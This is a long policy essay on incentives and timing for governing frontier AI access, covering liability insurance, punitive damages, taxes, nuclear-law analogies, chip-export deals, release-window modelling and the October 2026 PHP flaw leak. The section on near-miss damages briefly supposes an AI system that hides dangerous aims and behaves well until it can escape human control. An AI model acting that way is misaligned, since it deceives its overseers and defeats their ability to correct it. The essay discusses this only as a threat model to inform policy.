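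This works only if the insurer judges the risk better than its customer does, as nuclear insurers once did. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected a serious reactor accident about once in 400 years of operation, while a government report had estimated once in 20,000. According to Trout, the later accident record was closer to the insurers' estimate. But insurers failed to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001, and many had not realised that a pandemic would bring claims from closed businesses. Trout concludes that insurers price the dangers they know about fairly well but fail badly with those they haven't thought of. This is a serious weakness in insuring AI, which keeps surprising its own developers.

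Many insurers would rather avoid AI risks. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the government to help build a market for AI insurance. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) finds that policies explicitly cover some AI risks and exclude others, while older policies may cover some by accident because they never mention AI. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might sell catastrophe cover of a few hundred million dollars for 6–10% of the amount insured, but that probably none would offer much more than $500 million.

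Trout therefore proposes requiring only the few developers at the frontier to insure, each for at least $2 billion, against named catastrophes that insurers usually exclude. They couldn't use an insurance company that they owned outright, since no outsider would then have money at risk. The government would encourage them to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own together, and threaten to make the insurance industry form a pool if they refused. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, with Trout and Rune Kvist, 2026) adds that a mutual could enforce standards, review incidents and pay for safety research that no single company wants to fund. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which stands to gain from compulsory insurance, though it didn't fund the 2025 paper.

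An insurer could also be a stricter inspector than an auditor hired by the developer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that such auditors lose little if they are wrong, while an insurer has to pay the claims. Because they pay claims, American car insurers fund an institute that rates how well new cars avoid hitting pedestrians. But insurers competing for customers have sometimes underpriced risks or helped clients hide information. Trout prefers a single specialised insurer partly to avoid these problems.

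### Damages for near misses

Since nobody can collect the full cost of a catastrophe afterwards, Weil wants courts to charge developers for part of it earlier. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that works for a drug company and reveals its dangerous aims by doing limited harm, so people can shut it down. A more aware system might have behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control. Weil would have the court add punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, to reflect the larger disaster the developer had risked.

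In the worked example, the developer could not pay $80 billion of the $100 billion in damage. Because the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the developer has no reason to prevent $80 million of the expected harm. Suppose the model also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a related incident that does $100 million of damage. Punitive damages of $8 billion for that incident would cost the developer an expected $80 million. If the $30 million precaution halved both chances, it would save the developer $40 million in punitive damages and $10 million in liability for the catastrophe. Apart from a small amount of ordinary compensation, this $50 million saving would match society's, and the developer would take the precaution.

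Current American law doesn't readily support such an award. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. An $8 billion award would also be 80 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit multiple would be constitutional. Weil thinks legislation is a more likely route than the courts.

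The proposal also depends on near misses happening and coming to light. OpenAI's July intrusion into Hugging Face's systems is such a case, but a company facing an $8 billion award would have a strong reason to hide a near miss. Some developers might also find a cheap fix that stopped the small incidents, saving $80 million in expected punitive damages in the example, without making the catastrophe any less likely. Weil acknowledges this danger and wants the size of an award to depend on how much preventing the small harm also helps to prevent the large one.

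### Taxes and fines

The government can collect a tax without waiting for an accident. It could charge the developer for the $80 million of expected harm that the developer couldn't pay for, and reduce the charge to $40 million if the developer took the precaution. Spending $30 million on the precaution would then save the developer $50 million ($40 million in tax and $10 million in liability). Trout suggests a version in which the government acts as insurer of last resort and charges premiums based on risk. The premiums could then pay for safety research.

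The risk is hard to estimate. If officials put the chance at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the tax would fall by only $4 million and the developer would not take the precaution. A tax on something easy to measure, such as training computation, would avoid this problem, but it would charge careful and careless developers the same. It could reduce the amount of training without making any particular model safer. A high tax could also push development abroad. No government has taxed AI developers this way, so the effects are unknown.

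Fines are simpler, because a regulator only has to show that a company broke a rule. Skipping the precaution leaves the developer $20 million better off, so the expected fine has to be more than that. If regulators caught one violation in four, the fine would have to exceed $80 million. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is too small to change this decision on its own. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more, so a company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million. But a regulator can fine a company only for skipping a precaution that someone has already thought to require.

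### What nuclear law achieved

In the 1950s, US electricity companies refused to build nuclear reactors without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what they could owe for an accident. In return, they had to buy insurance and, after a severe release of radiation, give up most of their legal defences. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends a similar combination for frontier AI, with compulsory insurance and strict liability that falls only on the developer, up to a high cap.

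The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of coverage for nuclear accidents. Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5% surcharge. Together the layers provide about $16.3 billion, and Congress decides whether to pay for anything beyond that. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take almost seven years.

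The private layer of nuclear insurance is cheap. A site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million on average in 2025, or 0.2% of the amount insured, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The lowest price that Trout expects for AI catastrophe cover is 27 times as high, probably because insurers have almost no experience with the risk.

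Price-Anderson helped create the nuclear industry, and insurers have paid claims under it quickly. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, they advanced living expenses to families who left their homes, and eventually paid about $71 million. No American accident has gone beyond the first layer, so nobody knows how well the second would work. The second layer would not have covered a disaster like Fukushima, which has cost the Japanese public more than $90 billion. A similar accident at three American reactors would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion. Critics call the cap a subsidy because the industry doesn't pay for the worst accidents it could cause.

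Unlike a cap alone, the shared layer makes every owner pay for an accident at any reactor. Together with fear of regulation and of losing public trust, this gives owners a reason to watch each other. They have also formed an institute that inspects plants and shares good practice. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute sent them to the company's board and the regulator, which helped to remove the top executives.

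An article in Lawfare proposes that frontier AI developers should likewise be jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them can't pay for. Suppose five developers, each able to pay $20 billion, shared liability for the $100 billion harm in the example. The $30 million precaution would reduce each developer's expected liability by $10 million, so none would pay for it alone. But the other four would gain if they could require the developer responsible to take the precaution, or if they could split its cost. They would need an organisation to arrange this, and Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that it could be a mutual insurer. Competing laboratories would have to show the insurer information that they normally keep from each other.

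AI differs from nuclear power in ways that make the law harder to copy. Everyone knows who operates a reactor, while an AI disaster might involve a developer, a company that fine-tuned the model and a criminal. If only the developer had to pay, the others would have less reason to be careful. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes about what counts as an AI incident. With five AI developers instead of 95 reactors, one flaw in a widely used method could bankrupt several contributors at once.

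The last problem is a reason to bring in outside money. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes adding federal reinsurance above private policies and an industry pool. AI Frontiers suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. Either would help compensate victims, but would make developers more careful only if riskier companies had to pay more.

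### Rewards for developers and defenders

A tax credit would change the developer's decision directly. If the government paid more than $20 million of the $30 million cost, the developer would take the precaution because its share of the cost would be less than the $10 million it would save. The government wouldn't have to estimate the chance of disaster exactly, but it would have to stop companies from relabelling ordinary engineering as safety work.

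Public computing helps researchers do work that companies have little reason to fund. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists American, British and European projects to provide it. Governments could attach conditions, such as publishing safety results or protecting any powerful model that researchers train. Public projects are small, though. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer cost £585 million, while Belfield expected a leading AI data centre to need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment by 2030. Academic researchers may use public computers to find better safety methods, but there is no good evidence yet that public computing changes what frontier developers do.

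Purchasing conditions affect developers more directly. A company that earned $100 million a year from government contracts would spend $30 million on a precaution rather than lose them. A company with few such contracts could ignore the condition. Governments may also use their buying power to weaken a safeguard. The June 2026 memorandum against vendors disabling government systems protects military operations from a sudden shutoff, but it also limits a vendor's ability to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. Nobody has measured how purchasing conditions have affected frontier developers' safety decisions.

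A legal safe harbour protects a company from some lawsuits if it meets a standard. Its value depends on how much the company expects to lose in court. In the worked example, complete protection would save the developer $20 million in expected liability, which isn't enough to justify a $30 million precaution. A safe harbour is therefore a weak incentive where liability is weak. Victims would also lose their claims against a developer that followed an outdated standard. The Price-Anderson Act is the best precedent for giving companies legal protection if they meet certain conditions, and it led companies to build reactors. But it limits their liability instead of removing it, and it works alongside detailed licensing.

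Paid early access for defenders offsets a developer's incentive to restrict a model too much. Project Glasswing's usage credits do this, but they cover use of the model whether or not a fix follows. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks flaws found with AI, ranks them and sends them to the defenders who need to act. Commey notes that Gold Eagle had begun receiving and ranking reports but had published no figures on repair times or harm prevented. Sponsors could get more protection for their money by paying for tested fixes and help installing them.

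### Chips in exchange for regulation

Access to advanced chips can also reward countries for regulating AI. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states with certified regulation of frontier AI. A new International AI Agency would set the standards and check compliance. A state that failed could regain access by meeting the standards later.

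The precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Its members may export nuclear material and processing equipment only under safeguards that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and can still get civilian nuclear technology.

| | Nuclear treaty | Belfield's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled goods | Nuclear material and equipment | Large quantities of the most advanced AI chips |
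| Condition for buyers | IAEA safeguards | Certified regulation of frontier AI |
| Inspector | IAEA, founded in 1957 | A new International AI Agency |
| Makers of controlled goods | 6 to 59 for each item | 1 to 3 at many steps of production |

Belfield would start with the supply chain by having chip makers and large buyers record each advanced chip in a registry. Auditors would randomly check that chips were where the registry listed them. Later chips could have hardware that confirmed their location or disabled them without renewed permission. Member states would make chip exports depend on a state's AI regulation only after these measures were in place. States might join because they feared unsafe models built elsewhere, or because they didn't want companies moving to a country with no rules. They would also want to keep buying chips, which go out of date too quickly to stockpile.

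The nuclear record is partly encouraging. Almost every country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspections also took time to develop, since the IAEA's model agreement for them dates from the early 1970s, and AI regulators may not have that much time.

The offer's credibility depends mostly on the United States. A government considering it would have to believe that it would get chips if it complied and lose them if it didn't. Washington's reversals on chip exports since May 2025 make both harder to believe. A treaty with guaranteed deliveries would be more convincing than a policy that one agency can change. The United States would also be asking other countries to regulate frontier models more strictly than it does. Hashim and colleagues describe three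 bills that would let a new Commerce Department regulator block dangerous models, but none has passed. One of them, a revised FRONTIER Act, would no longer override stronger state laws.

The size of the reward depends on what a country could get elsewhere. If Huawei's chips would give it 60% of the benefit of Nvidia's, only the other 40% is a reason to comply. The reward could therefore be large for a Gulf state that wants huge data centres soon and much smaller for China, which is building its own supply chain. It is weakest for the United States, which has the most advanced developers. The United States already has the chips, and the allies that help to make them are unlikely to withhold them. Belfield concedes that the agreement could also encourage smuggling, seem unfair to excluded states and antagonise China.

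### Sharing the benefits

Offering countries a share in what AI produces could make a bargain more attractive and less unequal. The agency Belfield proposes would promote research and access as well as check safeguards. Belfield also describes a joint project in which the United States, its allies and AI companies would share the cost of building frontier models. The project could copy the F-35 fighter programme, which gave partners that contributed more money more technology and earlier deliveries. But the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and overspending, and a similar AI project would favour rich allies over the countries least able to build their own models.

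Poorer countries might gain more from cheap hosted access to models for medicine, farming or education. The supplier could end that access if a government broke its promises, which gives the government a reason to keep them. But after the June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's models, a careful government would want a guarantee before relying on this access.

China is making a competing offer. In its 2025 action plan on AI governance, it promises open-source cooperation and help for developing countries to build their own capacity. In July 2026, its World AI Conference recorded an agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. A country that can download Kimi K3.1 Pro without accepting any safeguards will want something much better in return for regulating its developers.

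## When should access rules be set?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government can control it easily, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and control is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British Royal Commission from the early days of the car, which thought the worst problem was the dust cars raised from untarred roads.

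### How well the dilemma fits AI

The dilemma is more severe for published model weights than it was for cars, because nobody can recall the weights. It applies less well to hosted models, because their providers keep control however many people use them. The dilemma therefore matters most for the few irreversible decisions.

Researchers can partly foresee AI's harms. They expected AI to help hackers and makers of biological weapons years before any model could give either much help, but they couldn't say which model would do so first or how well existing defences would hold. They know far less about loss of control, which has no record of past disasters to learn from.

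An AI capability can spread in months, whereas cars took decades to become indispensable. But the cycle restarts with each generation of models, so a government that acts too late on one generation can apply what it learned to the next. Collingridge advised relying less on forecasts and keeping the ability to correct decisions that turn out badly.

### How far AI moves while officials write a rule

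METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if officials take 18 months to write a rule, the horizon doubles five times, so a rule first drafted for models with a one-hour horizon could take effect when the horizon is 32 hours. Even in the 240 days that White House reviews and public comment can take, the horizon would grow about 4.6-fold.

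The doubling time seems fairly reliable as a description of METR's tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10% error in the doubling time would put the 18-month rise between 23-fold and 47-fold.

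It is much less clear what a 32-fold rise means outside the tests. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold rises. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

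A model's danger doesn't grow in proportion to its horizon. But even if progress on real work is half as fast, with a doubling every 7.2 months, the horizon would grow almost sixfold in 18 months, so a rule that names a particular capability or amount of computation may be out of date when it takes effect. A rule about procedure, such as a duty to protect weights or report incidents, goes out of date more slowly because it doesn't depend on what current models can do.

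### Preparing for capabilities to spread

Some researchers would rather prepare society for dangerous AI capabilities than try to contain them permanently. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued that limits on development and diffusion become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and block beneficial uses along with harmful ones. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made the best-known version of the argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She was responding to proposals to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, locking down model weights and adding safeguards. She agreed with the proposals' supporters that AI could make mass-casualty attacks much easier and that some people would attempt them.

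Toner distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. Rules with a frontier target concern the best models of the day, which need ever larger clusters of chips, so officials have only a few projects to watch. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice hack the US power grid. That ability gets cheaper every year, and if it needs a world-class cluster at first, it often needs only a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

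To illustrate the difficulty, Toner imagines that building a nuclear weapon took less uranium each year. Inspectors would at first watch enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real nuclear controls have been difficult enough without that problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* says they have involved treaties, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that they were enforceable only because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

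Toner proposes that governments use the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. For hacking, they could train the operators of critical infrastructure, build new defensive tools into widely used software and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, and invest in disease monitoring and in vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner, who isn't an expert in either field, offers these examples only as a sketch of the scale of effort required.

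Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by using limited restrictions to delay the spread of a capability, which Toner supports. They can also lengthen it by detecting the capability sooner, for instance through uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. In early 2025, Toner judged that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

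The buffers have been short since then. Open-weight models trail the frontier by only a few months on most measures, which leaves little time to retrain the staff of every water company. Toner conceded that a buffer might be too short, or the necessary changes too hard, to prevent great damage. She also limited the argument to misuse, because societies have long experience adapting to dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than people.

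Preparation also can't protect people if the defence takes longer to build than the buffer lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a freely available model creates a 1% chance each month of a catastrophic pandemic, and that adequate defences take three years to build. If the model spreads after five months, the world is exposed for 31 months, with a 27% chance of catastrophe. If restrictions hold for two years, the exposure lasts 12 months and the chance falls to 11%. Supporters of strict control can therefore accept all of Toner's claims about falling costs and still want the longest possible delay.

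This reply justifies a long delay but not a permanent one, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Toner notes that many supporters of non-proliferation, when pressed, turn out to want a delay of a year or two. Foreign developers, who now publish strong models within months, would have to delay too. Restricting the materials for making pathogens may be easier than restricting the model, since someone who has downloaded a model still needs DNA. Screening DNA orders would still work after the model had spread, if suppliers everywhere took part.

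### Will defenders be ready in time?

Commey built a mathematical model to compare four release policies. A developer can keep the AI model hosted under controlled access, offer it to selected defenders before publishing the weights (a defender-first window), publish the weights immediately with safeguards, or publish them with almost no safeguards.

Three groups respond to the choice. Sophisticated attackers look for a substitute if they can't get the model. Opportunists mostly act when access is easy. Defenders, a large and varied group, also look for substitutes, usually with less money. Commey assumes that harm grows disproportionately as the attackers' lead over the defenders widens. Everyday misuse by opportunists adds to the harm, and the ordinary benefits of access offset it. Publishing the weights adds a one-time harm because nobody can recall them. Later harms and benefits count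 for less than early ones.

Publishing a model may not be the better policy even where restricting it delays defenders more than capable attackers, because publication also helps opportunists. The case for publication is stronger when the attacker is a state that already has an equivalent model. Withholding the model then doesn't hinder that state and may deprive defenders of a tool, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents enough harm by others.

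For a defender-first window, Commey calculates the chance that a selected defender finishes installing protection before an adversary finds a substitute and before the model becomes public:

P = m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t))

Here *m* is the defenders' deployment rate and *s* is the adversary's rate of finding a substitute, both per year. The window lasts *t* years, and *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The fraction m/(m + s) is the defenders' chance of finishing first if the window never closed. The rest of the formula is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

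Suppose *m* is 2.5, so a defender needs 4.8 months on average, and *s* is 3, so an adversary needs four months. A 30-day window, the length of the US government's review of new models, gives the defender about a 17% chance of a head start, and a three-month window gives about 34%. These inputs are illustrative. The value of *m* is Commey's baseline, but the value of *s* is about three times the baseline of 0.95 and is closer to the pace at which open-weight models now follow the frontier.

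| Defender's average time | Adversary's average time | 30-day window | 3-month window | 1-year window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months (m = 2.5) | 4 months (s = 3) | 17% | 34% | 45% |
| 4.8 months (m = 2.5) | 12.6 months (s = 0.95) | 18% | 42% | 70% |
| 1.2 months (m = 10) | 4 months (s = 3) | 50% | 74% | 77% |
| 24 months (m = 0.5) | 3 months (s = 4) | 3% | 8% | 11% |

In a 30-day window, the adversary's speed has little effect on the defender's chance of success. Slowing the adversary from four months to over a year raises that chance by about one percentage point, while making the defender four times as fast triples it. A government planning a short window should therefore focus on helping defenders install fixes. Keeping the model away from adversaries matters more when the window is long.

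The last row is Commey's own example of a nearly useless window. The defender is so slow and the adversary so fast that even an unlimited window would give only an 11% chance of a head start.

Commey's baseline for defenders looks plausible. With *m* at 2.5, half of defenders finish within 3.3 months. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that, according to the ratings company Moody's, organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting. But that figure is for known flaws, and defenders given a new model must first find the flaws and write the fixes.

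The formula describes one typical defender. If every defender had the same 34% chance of being ready in time, about a third would be ready on average, and an attacker could target any of the rest. Commey also assumes constant rates, so a defender who has worked for four months is no closer to finishing than one who started today. In reality a fix takes some minimum time to write and test, so very short windows are even less useful than the formula suggests.

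### Which policy wins?

Commey ran the full comparison with 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including how fast each side finds substitutes, how much opportunists misuse the model and how large a drawback it is that nobody can recall published weights. Of the four policies, publishing with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of the combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%.

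These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they aren't probabilities that a policy is right. Commey spread the settings evenly across those ranges without evidence that each setting is equally likely in the real world. Controlled access won in 7.7% of settings when Commey narrowed the ranges and in 32.3% when Commey widened them. Commey also kept the same order of benefits in every run, with open weights highest, then the window, then controlled access.

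The comparison is useful for showing which facts would change the answer. Controlled access was the best policy in 2.5% of the settings in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse, but in 38.2% of those in the highest quarter. Publishing with safeguards did better as having more varied defenders added more protection. With Commey's baseline inputs, the best policy was a defender-first window of 1.72 years, only slightly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards. Commey warns against taking that length as a recommendation, because the model allowed a maximum of two years. Developers also couldn't count on keeping rivals from publishing for that long.

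### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Commey leaves out the possibility that selected defenders leak what they know. A software emergency in October 2026 shows how they could. Researchers using AI models had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of the websites whose language is known. Either flaw could let a stranger take control of a server without a password. PHP's security team and a group of outsiders kept the details secret while developers worked on a fix. This gave the team and the outsiders much the same head start as a defender-first window would.

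*What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) gives the dates for one of the flaws. The team opened a confidential report on 27 August. A developer proposed a fix on 25 September and finished it on 18 October, after changing 390 files. A 30-day window starting on 27 August would have closed the day after the developer proposed the fix.

The flaws became public on 20 October, when an anonymous user posted about them on the forum Hacker News. Screenshots spread, and the security company watchTowr publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. PHP released its fixes the next day. Daubois says this was a day earlier than planned, but *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) gives 21 October as the scheduled date.

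Some attackers already knew about the flaws. Amazon recorded an attempt to use them on 17 October, four days before the fixes came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The leak came three days after that attempt, so it can't have been the source. The attackers may have found the flaws independently or heard about them from someone who knew the secret. Either way, the head start ended before the public leak, 51 days after the confidential report.

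The leak also left defenders to act on rumours. CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026), an advisory from the EU institutions' cybersecurity team, could only tell organisations to prepare to patch immediately and to consider taking exposed applications off the public internet. Daubois found that the rumours were roughly right about the severity but wrong about most of the details. The most repeated advice helped with only one of the two flaws. None of the articles Daubois read mentioned the temporary measure that the official report put first for the other. Anyone running a secret window should therefore have emergency instructions ready to publish if the secret gets out.

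Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that exploitation attempts multiplied after the release. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP, and the project issued fixes only for versions 8.2 to 8.5, although the faulty mechanism goes back to 5.3. Organisations around the world scrambled to respond, and in December Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. A quick response can prevent damage, so the amount of damage alone can't settle that question.

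Collingridge's dilemma explains only some of this. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reported that a small team of maintainers knew about the problem long before it became public. EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) adds that, according to the PHP Foundation, consensus decision-making and a shortage of specialists slowed work on one flaw for months. The maintainers knew of a problem while they could still fix it quietly, but they lacked the people and procedures to do so quickly, so earlier warning would not have helped them much without more staff.

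Commey's formula can include leaks as another way for an adversary to catch up. If leaks happened on average once every six months, their rate would be 2 per year, and *s* would rise from 3 to 5. The chance of a head start in a three-month window would fall from 34% to 28%. Admitting more defenders protects more systems but also makes a leak more likely, so a developer shouldn't invite as many as possible.

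### Rules that respond to new evidence

A government can avoid some of the delay in rulemaking by agreeing in advance on triggers, which specify what will happen if a model passes a certain test. The rule is then already in force when such a model arrives, so developers know what to expect and officials don't have to argue about the principle in the middle of a crisis. Anthropic's safety policy works this way, requiring stricter testing, safeguards and security once a model crosses a defined capability threshold. The PHP team also included a trigger in its advance notice, reserving the right to release its fixes early if details became public or attacks appeared.

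Triggers depend on good measurements, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that the capabilities they track are getting harder to measure. Commey points out that capability alone is also an incomplete trigger. Two equally capable models may call for different treatment if one has a substitute, or if defenders can respond to one much faster. A better rule would combine a test of the model with a check on what is already available, and would set conditions for loosening restrictions as well as tightening them.

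Temporary powers suit dangers that nobody thought to write a trigger for. The FRONTIER Act would let an official suspend a model for 45 days, so the official could act on weak evidence and use the time to get better evidence. But vague powers invite arbitrary use. Lawfare accepts that some government review is probably necessary, but argues that a process with unknown standards and contested legal authority is unlikely to make anyone reliably safer. Such a process may also reward companies for getting on well with officials. Temporary powers can also become permanent through renewal. The US national emergency over Iran, which President Carter declared in 1979, was still in force more than 45 years later.

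An expiry date applies the same idea to a whole law. The law lapses unless legislators vote to renew it, so they have to reconsider it with newer evidence. Expiry dates have had mixed results. The US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons lapsed in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it. Congress also set many of the surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act to expire in 2005, but made most of them permanent and kept extending others until 2020. For AI, the date should be early enough for the review to be useful. The proposed ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China would last at least 18 months, long enough for five doublings at METR's rate.

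What happens by default when a restriction expires matters most if the restriction prevents something irreversible. A legislature can restore a limit on customers a month after it lapses through neglect, but if a ban on publishing model weights lapses, a developer can publish them that day, and publication can't be undone. For restrictions like this ban, a short automatic extension with a public explanation would be a sensible precaution, provided that officials could use it only once.

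The last option is a window that ends when defenders have finished their work. Commey suggests tying it to milestones, such as tested patches, protected systems, coverage of the open-source software that others rely on, and help for organisations that couldn't install fixes by themselves. This fits the purpose of the delay better than a fixed date does, because a three-month window protects no one if nobody installs the fixes, however secret the model stays.

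But some milestones would never be reached. Servers running very old versions of PHP won't get an official patch, and Project Glasswing's partners found flaws far faster than maintainers recorded fixes. A company that profits from exclusive access would also have little reason to hurry. The window should therefore end at a chosen level of protection, such as patches on 80% of exposed systems, or on a fixed final date if that comes sooner. It should also end early if a substitute appears, because waiting longer would only hold back defenders outside the programme.

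### The costs of acting too early and too late

A government that acts too early gives up benefits to prevent a danger that may not exist. It may also regulate the wrong thing, as when officials worried about dust from cars, and create interest groups that defend the rule after it stops being useful. False alarms also make people slower to respond to the next warning. But if the government acts too late, everyone may already have the capability it wants to control.

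Officials can use rough numbers for each to work out how sure they need to be that a model is dangerous. Suppose a three-month window costs $1 billion in delayed benefits, and a dangerous model would do $20 billion of damage to unprepared defenders. If the window gives defenders a 34% chance of preparing in time, it saves an expected $6.8 billion when the model is dangerous. The window is then worth its cost if the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 15%. Extending it to six months would cost another $1 billion but raise the chance of preparing in time only to 43%. The extension would be worth its cost only if the chance that the model is dangerous were at least 58%.

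On these invented figures, moderate suspicion is enough to justify a short delay, but a long one requires good evidence. The first three months of delay would be more valuable if defenders worked faster. If the possible harm were larger, less evidence would be needed for either delay, so a small probability of harm might justify a long delay for a model that could help start a pandemic. The calculation assumes that the delay can be enforced, which a single company or country can't guarantee.

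Biology is an encouraging example of acting early. In 1974 leading scientists asked their colleagues to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The US government issued strict guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them two years later, as experience suggested that the risks were smaller than people had feared. The early rules slowed some research, but officials could correct them. Those officials also had an easier task than AI regulators do, because most of the work took place in laboratories that depended on public grants. AI companies have far more money at stake and rivals abroad who may not pause.

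A government can reduce the risks of acting too early and too late by setting some rules before others. It can immediately require developers to secure their model weights and report incidents, because those duties are useful even if the worst fears are wrong. It can also pass emergency powers and triggers before it needs them, since they impose little burden until someone uses them. Limits on what hosted models may do for customers can wait for better evidence, because a provider can change those models quickly. The government has to decide sooner whether to allow publication of the weights of a model with a new and dangerous ability, because the developer could publish them before anyone has finished testing the model.

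## Who should decide who gets access?

Until June 2026, American AI companies decided for themselves who could use their strongest models. By the end of that month, the US government was approving some of their customers individually, although Congress had passed no law for that purpose.

### From company choice to government clearance

In April, Anthropic decided on its own to limit Mythos Preview to selected defenders. According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, the model's hacking ability started the process that led to an executive order. President Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but put it off, saying he didn't like "certain aspects" of it. The delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back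 Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The unsigned draft gave the government 90 days to review a model, according to the privacy association IAPP, and the final order cut this to 30.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. The order also gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, let the government examine it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early.

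Those 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners then have it to themselves. The order also covers only hacking ability, so it wouldn't apply to a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. On 12 June it received the Commerce Department's order barring all foreign nationals from both models, and it switched them off for everyone. Anthropic said the order gave no specific details of the security concern.

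Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, then asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, all approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The same day, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations.

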